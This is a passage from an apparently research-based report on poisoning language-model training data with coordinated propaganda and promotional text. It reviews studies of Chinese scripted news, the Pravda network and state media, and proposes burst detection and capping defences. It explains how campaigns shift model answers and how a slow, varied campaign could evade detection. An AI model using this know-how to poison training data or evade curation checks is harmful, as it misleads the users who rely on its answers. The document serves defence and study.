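A score of 0.2 means that two texts share a fifth of their sequences. Their Jaccard similarity, the measure behind MinHash, would be m / (2n − m), or about 0.11. With FineWeb's setting, MinHash would match fewer than one in a million such pairs. This score can therefore reveal scripted passages inside pages that near-duplicate removal would keep. The researchers report that human readers generally suspected copying when they saw matched pairs.

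About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is roughly four matches for every source article and 41 for every page from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains, so most of the scripted wording had spread to other sites.

The share was much higher on subjects the government cares about. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. As in the kitchen scale example, a small part of the whole corpus can be a large part of the text on one subject. These percentages don't directly measure the poisoner's share, though, because a matching document may share only a passage, and a document without a match may still support the government.

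Commercial models had apparently seen some of the same text. Given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from CulturaX.

Waight and colleagues then tested how the text affects a model by comparing written answers, as described earlier for political text. They trained Llama 2 13B further on up to 64,000 documents of scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news or general Chinese web text, then applied standard English post-training. All three versions gave more favourable answers about China's government than the original, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After 6,400 scripted documents, the model's answer to a Chinese prompt was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time.

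This is direct evidence that poisoning without a trigger can affect a model's written answers and survive some post-training. But the conditions favoured a large effect. Llama 2's original training data contained relatively little Chinese text to compete with the scripted text, which came in a concentrated block after pretraining. Mixing the same 6,400 documents into trillions of other tokens would probably have a smaller effect.

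The researchers also compared commercial models' answers in different languages. Human judges comparing pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for prompts about other subjects. A wider test covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. For countries with less media freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

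The cross-country result is only a correlation. People who write in a country's own language may view it more favourably for reasons other than state control, and media freedom varies with many other national differences. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the combined results. The training experiment makes that explanation plausible, but it can't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from scripted news.

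A government can both add text that supports its message and suppress text that contradicts it, which raises D and lowers E in the share formula. The kitchen scale company can only publish more praise, so these results probably overstate what a commercial campaign could do with the same number of documents.

### Why small languages are easier to influence

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to state media worldwide. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, consists of every page in FineWeb and FineWeb2 that came from a list of state media websites. It contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, all of which had already passed those corpora's filters.

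FineWeb's builders deduplicated each snapshot separately, so the same article can appear in several snapshots. Li, Haider and colleagues estimate that deduplicating the whole corpus would reduce the 118 million articles to 58 million. One pass of training on all 118 million would therefore include each distinct article about twice on average.

In English, state media make up a small and falling share of the corpus, from 0.36% of pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, outlets under editorial control by a government rose from 39% to 93% of state media pages. Multiplying the two shares shows that this was mostly a loss of independent text:

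| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent public outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The researchers attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers that blocked web crawlers, which independent outlets did much more often. A message can thus gain share without anyone publishing more of it, because its competitors have left the corpus. (The researchers applied labels from 2025 to every year. With labels from 2022, the controlled share of state media pages would have risen from 33% to 82%.)

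State media supply much more of the text in some smaller languages. The last column multiplies the first two:

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
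| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

The Uyghur figure includes state media from every country, so it does not measure how much of the text comes from the Chinese government. The Norwegian figure comes entirely from independent public broadcasters, so its high share of state media is not a sign of propaganda. State media websites supply only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages because there is so much other Chinese text.

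Li, Haider and colleagues got the 0.2% by counting pages on state media websites, while Waight and colleagues got 1.64% by counting matching text wherever it appeared. Only 12% of those matches came from known government or news domains, so counting by website would have missed most of them.

Small languages are easier to influence because they have less competing text. Suppose a campaign publishes the same 100 articles in two languages, one with 9,900 other pages on the subject and the other with 100. The campaign supplies 1% of the pages on that subject in the first language and 50% in the second. Machine translation makes it very easy to add languages, and DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) lists Catalan, Basque and Welsh among the Pravda network's languages.

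Text in other languages may give some protection against a campaign in one language, because models carry part of what they learn from one language to another. Waight and colleagues found that training on scripted Chinese news also shifted answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the training text. If competing evidence carries over in the same way, English reporting would give less protection in a language with a different script.

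### Training or live search?

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a page can influence an answer on the day it appears without entering a training set. The curation pipeline doesn't affect this route, and the operator can block a bad source at once. A test of a chatbot with search switched on therefore doesn't measure the effective poison dose.

Li, Haider and colleagues isolated this route in a retrieval experiment that changed only the documents four models could consult. They asked the models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Wikipedia articles increased how often the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia's account in seven of eight comparisons. State media lowered agreement in eight of 16 comparisons and raised it in two. The models received no further training, so the documents alone caused the change.

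Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found a similar language effect in the sources that search-based systems cite. For prompts in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% for English prompts. Russia and China account for most of the difference. The sample is small, and they present the results as hypotheses for later work to test.

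The best-known audits of chatbots on Russian propaganda don't isolate the effect of training. Bergmanis and colleagues cite one by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false stories in about a third of their answers. The American Sunlight Project cites a later ISD study that found Russian influence in roughly 18% of answers about the war in Ukraine. The project multiplies this rate by estimates of chatbot use to get at least 500,000 such answers a month in the European Union. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that chatbots cite the network's sites.

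The early results more likely came from live search. NewsGuard published its audit in 2025, and Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the English site in November 2024. Models already in use by then could have learned little from that site through Common Crawl, though their training data may have included its articles from other sources or in other languages.

A competing explanation to deliberate seeding is that chatbots repeat these stories because of data voids, which are subjects with little reliable text. Ordinary news outlets rarely write about an invented event before it becomes widely known, so a person or a chatbot with search will mostly find the sites that spread it. On this account, the lack of corrections matters more than the millions of articles.

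The share formula supports much of this argument. When E is zero, one page supplies 100% of the text on a subject, and another 10,000 pages cannot raise the share. Mass publishing should matter more on a subject with plenty of competing text, where the campaign's share would otherwise be tiny. Audits that mainly test a network's own false stories are likely to cover subjects with data voids, so their rates will overstate how often the network affects answers to ordinary questions.

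Both explanations could be true, because someone still has to publish the pages that fill a data void, and a network that covers thousands of subjects will fill more voids by chance. But they imply different remedies. If data voids are the main cause, publishing accurate articles about a false story should help even if the network's pages stay online. To compare the explanations, researchers could ask the same chatbots about well-covered and little-covered claims from the network, with search on and off.

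### How one developer removed propaganda

TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde. Bergmanis and colleagues describe two filters for Russian propaganda and say they know of no earlier model whose developers took this approach.

The first filter applies to all languages and removes every page from a list of blocked websites. The list includes the Pravda network and outlets under European Union sanctions. The developers regard compliance with those sanctions as a legal duty. The second filter applies only to Russian text, where the developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda after blocking the websites. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

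They treat Russian differently because Russian law suppresses one side of these debates. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can lead to up to 15 years in prison. They argue that the surviving text therefore reflects legal pressure more than public opinion, while writers in the model's other languages can disagree openly.

Blocking a known propaganda website is easy and removes little other text, but copies on other sites stay in the corpus. If Russian propaganda spreads as Chinese scripted news does, most of it would be on sites that aren't on any blocklist.

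The topic filter catches those copies, but it can't distinguish propaganda from criticism of propaganda. A Russian journalist's report on civilian deaths uses many of the same words as an official account of the fighting, so the filter may remove both. The model would then depend on what it learned in other languages for these subjects. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural detail, including forum discussions.

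They also don't know how well the filters worked. Training a second model without the filters would have cost too much, and they didn't test for political bias. They warn that the finished model may still produce Russian propaganda.

### Commercial text in training data

These campaigns are political. The closest commercial case in this evidence is the press releases that DFRLab found through Glassbridge. Companies had paid PR firms to distribute them, and Common Crawl could capture them because they didn't depend on scripts. Given a company's name, Llama 3.1 405B Base reliably supplied the phone number and web address from the company's press release. DFRLab also prompted the model to reproduce almost all of a press release for a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

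Paid promotional text can therefore pass a large developer's filters, and a model can memorise parts of it. A model that remembers a company's phone number may not recommend its products, and DFRLab did not test whether this model favoured the companies. It also didn't count how many press releases Common Crawl held or how many the model failed to recite, so the survival rate can't be calculated from these examples.

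Measuring a commercial campaign would be harder than measuring Pravda. Researchers can count Pravda's pages because investigators have published lists of its websites, and Waight and colleagues could search for scripted news because they already had the scripts. No such list exists for a company that promotes a kitchen scale through hundreds of unrelated sites, and its pages look like ordinary shop pages and reviews.

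## Can a sudden coordinated surge of text about one entity be caught before training?

Even without a list of a campaign's websites, a developer might notice a surge, which is a jump in the number of pages about a product above the usual level. As of early October 2026, no published pretraining pipeline appears to look for surges in text about individual entities, so a surge detector is still a proposal. It could probably catch a crude campaign about an established name. It would be much less reliable for a new name, which also tends to have the least competing text.

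### How a detector would work

A detector could run in four steps:

1. *Link mentions to entities.* Software finds names in each document and decides which person, company or product each one refers to.
2. *Count.* For every snapshot, the developer records how many documents mention each entity and how many different web domains they come from.
3. *Compare with the past.* The developer flags an entity if its counts are far above what its history predicts.
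4. *Examine the flagged text.* Further checks look for signs that one party arranged the surge.

The first step matters because many entities share a name. *Aligning Coordinated Text Streams through Burst Information Network Construction and Decipherment* (2016) gives the example of the Chinese form of "Williams", which surged from 27 to 31 January 2010 because Serena Williams played well at the Australian Open. A detector that counts only the name would also report a surge for every other Williams.

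The second step has to run before deduplication or use copy counts that the deduplication software saved. Deduplication cuts the kitchen scale company's 10,000 pages to 20, so a detector that counts only the surviving pages would miss most of the surge. Counting domains as well as documents distinguishes 10,000 pages on one website from 10,000 pages on 1,000 websites.

The counts also need dates, which some corpora lack. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) studied how web text changes over time and had to leave out the second version of NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus because it has no date field. When a corpus does record crawl dates, they can be much later than publication. For example, a page that went online in January may first appear in a March snapshot.

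Third, the developer has to correct for changes in the crawl itself. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of distinct web hosts doubled in one of their three corpora and tripled in the other two in 2017. Common Crawl had added addresses within two links of the million most popular domains that year. An entity's domain count could have doubled even if nobody had written anything new about it.

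Dividing an entity's mentions by the total number of documents in each snapshot corrects for the size of the crawl but not for its composition. If the added sites include many shops, products will gain more mentions than politicians. Comparing each entity with others of its kind would help, as would counting mentions only on websites that appear in every snapshot. The second method would miss campaigns on new websites, so a developer would need both methods.

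### How large a rise counts as a surge?

*Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) introduced the standard method for finding surges, which it calls bursts. Kleinberg wanted to organise his email around periods of intense activity. Simple methods that look at the gaps between messages tend to report many short, spurious bursts and break long ones into pieces. Kleinberg instead assumes that a stream of documents switches between a normal state and one or more busy states, and finds the sequence of states that best explains the data.

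One version of his method suits web snapshots, because it handles documents that arrive in batches. In the normal state, each document has a fixed probability of mentioning the entity, equal to the entity's share of all documents over the whole period. In the busy state, that probability is higher by a chosen factor, such as two. Each possible sequence of states has a cost with two parts:

- *Poor fit*: the cost rises when the state makes the observed counts unlikely.
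- *Switching*: entering the busy state has a fixed cost, while returning to normal is free.

The method picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. For an entity that few documents mention, treating a snapshot as busy improves the fit by approximately

gain = x × ln 2 − m

where *x* is the number of documents that mention the entity in that snapshot and *m* is the average over all snapshots. With Kleinberg's default setting, the cost of entering the busy state is the natural logarithm of the number of snapshots, which is about 2.5 for 12 snapshots.

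Suppose 12 snapshots of equal size contain ten pages each about the kitchen scale, except the last, which contains 60. The average is 14.2 and the gain is 27.4, far above the threshold of 2.5, so the method reports a burst. It would also report one if the last snapshot contained 20 pages, but not 19. Gains from consecutive snapshots add up, so three consecutive snapshots with 19 pages each would count as a burst.

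Kleinberg gives each burst a weight equal to its total gain. A developer could rank bursts by weight and examine as many as time allows. When Kleinberg ranked words in the titles of database papers this way, the top 30 included real trends such as "mining" and "xml", but also "data" and "base", largely because many authors had once written "database" as two words. An entity detector could make the same mistake when a company changes its name, unless the first step links the old name to the new one.

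### Why news defeats a simple baseline

A developer who tests millions of entities needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector tests 10 million entities every month, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms is

10,000,000 × 1 / 1,000,000 = 10 a month

One person could review ten cases in a day or two. But the figure depends on having the right model of ordinary variation.

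The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which describes documents that appear independently of one another at a steady average rate. For an entity with an average of ten documents a month, it gives slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of 29 or more. (It gives a 0.35% chance of 20 or more, so Kleinberg's default setting would flag tens of thousands of such entities a month by chance alone.)

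Attention doesn't follow this model. One event leads many people to write at once, and websites copy stories from one another. Under a Poisson distribution the variance, a measure of how widely the counts spread, equals the mean. Uneven attention makes the variance larger. The table below uses the negative binomial distribution, a common choice for uneven counts, and assumes that all 10 million entities average ten documents a month:

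| Variance of monthly counts | Chance of 29 or more | False alarms a month | Threshold for a one-in-a-million rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Poisson) | 0.8 in a million | 8 | 29 |
| 30 | 0.5% | 52,000 | 56 |
| 60 | 2.9% | 295,000 | 92 |

If the variance is only three times the mean, false alarms rise from eight to 52,000. The developer can reduce them by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses smaller campaigns. At a variance of 60, it would usually miss a campaign that raised the count from 10 to 80.

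Bursts can be common in data on other kinds of event. *Malware in the Future?* (2017) describes 366 weeks of cyber events in which the counts varied more than a Poisson model allows. Kleinberg's method found bursts in 36 of those weeks, or about 10%. The rate for a typical entity should be lower, because most products and people are much less eventful.

Kleinberg's busy state allows for some of this unevenness, but his model still assumes independent arrivals within each state. *Tracking Triadic Cardinality Distributions for Burst Detection in High-Speed Multigraph Streams* (2017) criticises burst models for relying on Poisson arrivals and for assuming that there are no spammers or bots. The objection to Poisson arrivals applies here too, but the one about spammers matters less because the developer is looking for spam. The main difficulty is that an election and an advertising campaign can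 produce the same counts, so the developer has to look at the text and where it comes from.

### Can a developer tell a campaign from news?

Several signals might separate the two, but each also has innocent causes:

| Signal | Why it suggests a campaign | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Many near-duplicates | One party may have supplied the text | News agency stories, quotations |
| Publication at the same time | Someone may have set a schedule | Breaking news, reviews held until a launch date |
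| Common ownership | Apparently separate sites may belong to one party | Newspaper groups, shop chains |
| New domains | Someone may have created the sites for the campaign | New businesses, event websites |
| One-sided evaluation | Independent writers usually disagree somewhat | Obituaries, disasters, widely liked products |
| Unusual persistence | Pages may vanish when payment stops, or remain without any change | News sites that delete or archive old stories |

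Deduplication already produces clusters of near-duplicates, so the first signal adds little work. But MinHash misses pages that share only a passage. Waight and colleagues could trace such passages in Chinese news because they had the scripts. For an unknown campaign, a developer could instead compare the flagged pages with one another. This is practical because the first stage reduces billions of documents to a small set. A match would be evidence of copying, but it wouldn't show who arranged it.

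Research on coordinated accounts addresses a similar problem on social media. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) uses accounts' behaviour and language to find unusual ones. *Tracking Triadic Cardinality Distributions* uses triangles, groups of three users who all interact with one another, because common spam affects them less than it affects simple counts. Both approaches need to know which user did what. A web crawl contains few such records, though comment sections sometimes show usernames. Error rates from social media would therefore be a poor guide to those for web domains.

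Domain ownership may be the most useful signal, because it can show that 200 apparently separate sources have the same owner. Carlini and colleagues used it to search for past attacks on image datasets, in which someone could buy an expired web domain and replace its images. For the dataset LAION-400M, at least one image had changed on 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains within about five months, so a changed image alone was weak evidence of an attack. They looked for domains where both an image and the owner had changed, and found none.

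In an older and smaller dataset, the researchers found one domain that met both conditions. It showed advertisements and belonged to a company that resells web addresses. A stricter test for changed images added two more domains, but neither had changed owners. Combining two weak signals reduced the number of cases from too many to check to a handful. Because the researchers found no attacks, they couldn't measure how many real ones this combination would miss.

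The combined false-alarm rate has to be very low. Suppose that each month 1% of the 10 million entities have a real news surge and 50 have a coordinated campaign, and that the first stage flags all 100,050. If the second stage detects 90% of the campaigns and misclassifies 1% of the news surges as campaigns, it will report 45 campaigns and 1,000 news surges. About 4% of its reports would be correct, and reviewing all 1,045 at ten minutes each would take 174 hours. For half the reports to be correct, the second stage could misclassify only about 0.045% of news surges.

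Multiplying the error rates of separate signals would also be a mistake, because the signals are not independent. A product launch can produce identical press releases, a new website and a day of enthusiastic reviews at once. Several signals together are strong evidence only if ordinary events rarely produce that combination.

A campaign that publishes slowly and varies its text is harder to catch at both stages, because its monthly counts stay closer to normal and its pages have less in common. A baseline updated with recent months keeps up with ordinary changes in web text, but it also gradually absorbs a slow campaign into what counts as normal for the entity. The developer can reduce this problem by comparing each month with both a recent and an older baseline, but this produces more false alarms for names that are steadily becoming better known.

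### What existing pipelines come closest?

Several published pipelines record some of the information needed to detect a coordinated surge, though they usually do so to measure quality. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these records can be used to find coordinated promotion.

The xGen-small pipeline has the most relevant records, because Nijkamp and colleagues store each document's crawl time and the number of snapshots and domains it appears in. A document that appears on hundreds of domains but in only one snapshot would be worth examining. The pipeline treats high counts as a possible reason to repeat a document, but a surge detector would have to flag a sudden spread across domains. It would also need to add up the counts for all documents about the same entity.

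Alrashed and Orabona use agreement between corpora as a sign of quality. They combine several web corpora for one language and keep a document in a "matched" subset if near-duplicates of it occur in at least two of the corpora. The matched subsets contain 30% to 36% of the deduplicated tokens in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. A model trained on the Arabic subset averaged 0.161 on benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for one trained on the best single Arabic corpus.

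The method could reduce the dose from a short campaign that only one corpus captured. But the corpora are mostly different selections from web crawls, so agreement means that two pipelines kept the same text, not that independent writers supported the same claim. If two pipelines each let through 10% of promotional pages, 1% of the pages would pass both if the decisions were independent, but 10% would pass both if the pipelines used similar filters and made the same decisions.

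Agreement also favours text that is old enough for several teams to have collected it. Corpora that predate a product's launch can't contain reviews of it, so a strict rule would discard both honest and promotional pages about it. Alrashed and Orabona acknowledge that a document can be good without appearing in two corpora. ArabicWeb24, the strongest of their single Arabic corpora, kept 93.8% of its documents after they removed duplicates across the collection, so most of its text was not in the others.

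Carlini and colleagues suggest that users of general web data might instead rely on agreement between websites, trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. This could stop someone who controls a few pages, but someone who publishes on many sites can fake that agreement. The rule would have to count independent owners instead of websites, which brings back the problem of identifying who owns each site.

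A simpler protection is to reduce the weight of very large duplicate clusters. Vinagre and colleagues generally give a document more weight when it has more copies, but they cap the weight for very large clusters, which they regard as a sign of spam or boilerplate. Their cap applies to each cluster separately, so it would not limit reworded advertisements that form clusters of their own.

Graf and colleagues propose the closest thing to a check for sudden change, which is to compare versions of the same page from different crawls and flag the page as higher risk if new user comments have appeared. This would flag many harmless pages, because any active discussion gains comments between crawls. It might work better combined with counts of the entities mentioned in the new comments. New comments on 1,000 unrelated pages would be unremarkable, but if 300 of them mentioned the same kitchen scale,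 the developer would have good reason to look. Graf and colleagues haven't tested either version.

Brandizzi likewise calls for research into better tools for detecting coordinated campaigns in training data.

### Does waiting help?

Waiting gives a developer more evidence about a surge. In the month it happens, the developer knows only that mentions of the subject have increased. Six months later, the developer can check whether independent sites kept discussing the subject and whether the pages are still online. A training run usually draws on many past snapshots, so this evidence is already available for most of the corpus, though not for the newest snapshots.

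Carlini and colleagues estimate how well their two timing defences might work on Wikipedia. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and saves articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia saved articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker who didn't know when a page would be saved would have about a 10% chance of getting an edit into the snapshot before editors removed it. They put the protected share at 89.5%, assuming that nobody automatically restores removed edits.

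The other defence holds articles back so that trusted editors can correct them. Editors make about 50% of their reversions within five minutes of the edit and 90% within a day. Holding articles for a day would therefore cut short-lived vandalism in the snapshot about fivefold.

Both defences would be weaker in editions with fewer moderators. Carlini and colleagues also estimated the share of malicious edits that could enter a snapshot in 35 other languages. The share was higher than the 6.5% for English in 22 of them, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

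These figures don't apply to ordinary websites. Waiting works for Wikipedia because editors correct articles in the meantime, but nobody corrects a company's own promotional page. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted curator and that web pages can change by any amount between visits. For the open web, a delay helps only if the developer uses it to gather evidence or if other people publish competing text before it ends.

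The defence in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) trains several classifiers on data from different periods and combines their predictions. This limits the influence of any one period without identifying the poison. If there were 24 classifiers, each trained on a different month of data, a two-month campaign could affect only two of them, however much text it contained.

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* measures attacks by their earliness, which is how far in advance they began, and their duration. If either stays below a limit, the method can guarantee that a particular prediction won't change, even with an unlimited number of poisoned samples. But it relies on combining the outputs of several models, which is harder with a language model's advice than with a classifier's label, and pretraining 24 large models would be extremely expensive. Capping the text from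 any one month would follow the same principle at much lower cost, but without the guarantee. Neither approach would help much against a campaign that lasts for years.

### What should a developer do with a flagged surge?

The right response depends on how sure the developer is that the surge is coordinated. Suppose deduplication removes only some of the kitchen scale company's templated pages, and 190 reach the corpus in one snapshot. Suppose also that all documents are the same length. In one case, the scale is an established product with 30 older independent pages, ten new ones and an encyclopedia article shown three times. In the other, the scale is new, and all 40 independent pages appear in the same month as the company's.

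| Response | Company's share, established scale | Company's share, new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 82% | 83% |
| Keep 20 pages from the surge at random | 36% | 83% |
| Keep five pages from each owner | 10% | 11% |
| Remove or delay the whole surge | 0% | No text left |
| Remove only the company's pages | 0% | 0% |

A cap per entity is easy to apply, since the developer only needs to limit how many pages about the scale come from one month. The cap helps with the established product because most of the text competing with the company's pages is older. For the new product, it removes company pages and independent pages in equal proportion, so the company's share stays at 83%. The cap still lowers the company's dose from 190 pages to about 17, which could matter if the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents, as it does with backdoors.

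A cap per owner works in both cases, but only if the developer can identify the owners. The table assumes that no other owner has more than five pages. A cap per cluster is easier to apply because it needs only the results of deduplication, but it does little against reworded copies. Either cap is also fairly safe when the detector is wrong. If a newspaper group published the same report 200 times, most of the copies would be removed but the report would stay in the corpus.

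Removal has the largest benefit, but it also does the most harm when the detector is wrong. It can also be abused. If a developer removed everything about an entity after a surge, someone could cause a surge to get honest text about a rival removed. The developer should therefore remove only pages with strong evidence of coordination.

A delay is easier to reverse, because the developer can add the pages to a later corpus. Some developers already accept long delays. For example, the Portuguese web archive that Vinagre and colleagues used holds pages back for a year to avoid taking visitors from the original publishers. But a model trained on year-old text will lack information about a recent election or a newly discovered car fault. Delaying only the flagged surges would limit the loss, though those surges would include much of the most important news.

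Human reviewers can use information that software may miss, such as a company's announcement that it has paid for a series of articles. They can handle a few hundred cases a month at most, so they are best used for cases where the estimated dose is large relative to the competing text. They also need written rules, especially for political subjects. A reviewer who disagrees with a movement could easily mistake its supporters for a coordinated campaign, and a developer would have a conflict of interest when judging text about its own products.

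Developers could reasonably start by capping large clusters routinely, then apply a cap per owner when the evidence of common ownership is good, and send only the most suspicious cases to reviewers. To test this before using it, they could add a known set of synthetic promotional pages to a private copy of old snapshots, then measure how many of those pages the detector finds and how many real surges it flags. No one appears to have published such a test.

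### Honest surges and entities with no past

The hardest honest cases share nearly all the signs of a campaign:

- *Product launches.* A manufacturer sends the same press release to hundreds of sites, and reviewers publish on the day it permits. Some of this text is promotional, but the independent reviews are the evidence that a model most needs.
- *Breaking news.* Thousands of sites may print the same agency report within hours. The text is valuable because it is new, and there may be no older text to replace it.
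- *Grassroots causes.* Supporters often copy a shared statement, set up new websites and express one point of view. The coordination is real, but it reflects the opinions of many people, while a company's campaign may reflect only one.

Knowing who owns the pages helps with the last case, since many separate owners would point to a real movement. It doesn't settle how much weight a model should give to a shared statement. Keeping a few copies is a sensible compromise, because the statement stays in the corpus without overwhelming everything else on the subject.

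An entity with no history has no normal level. If a product first appears in the last of 12 snapshots, Kleinberg's method with the settings above reports a burst once there are five pages. Almost every successful new product, musician or local politician would trigger an alarm.

The developer could instead compare a new entity with others of the same kind at the same age. If new kitchen scales typically attract pages from 20 to 100 domains in their first three months, a new scale with pages on 5,000 domains would stand out. This would catch extreme cases, but new entities vary so much that the threshold would have to be high. A campaign for an obscure name could stay well below it, because it needs few pages to dominate the subject.
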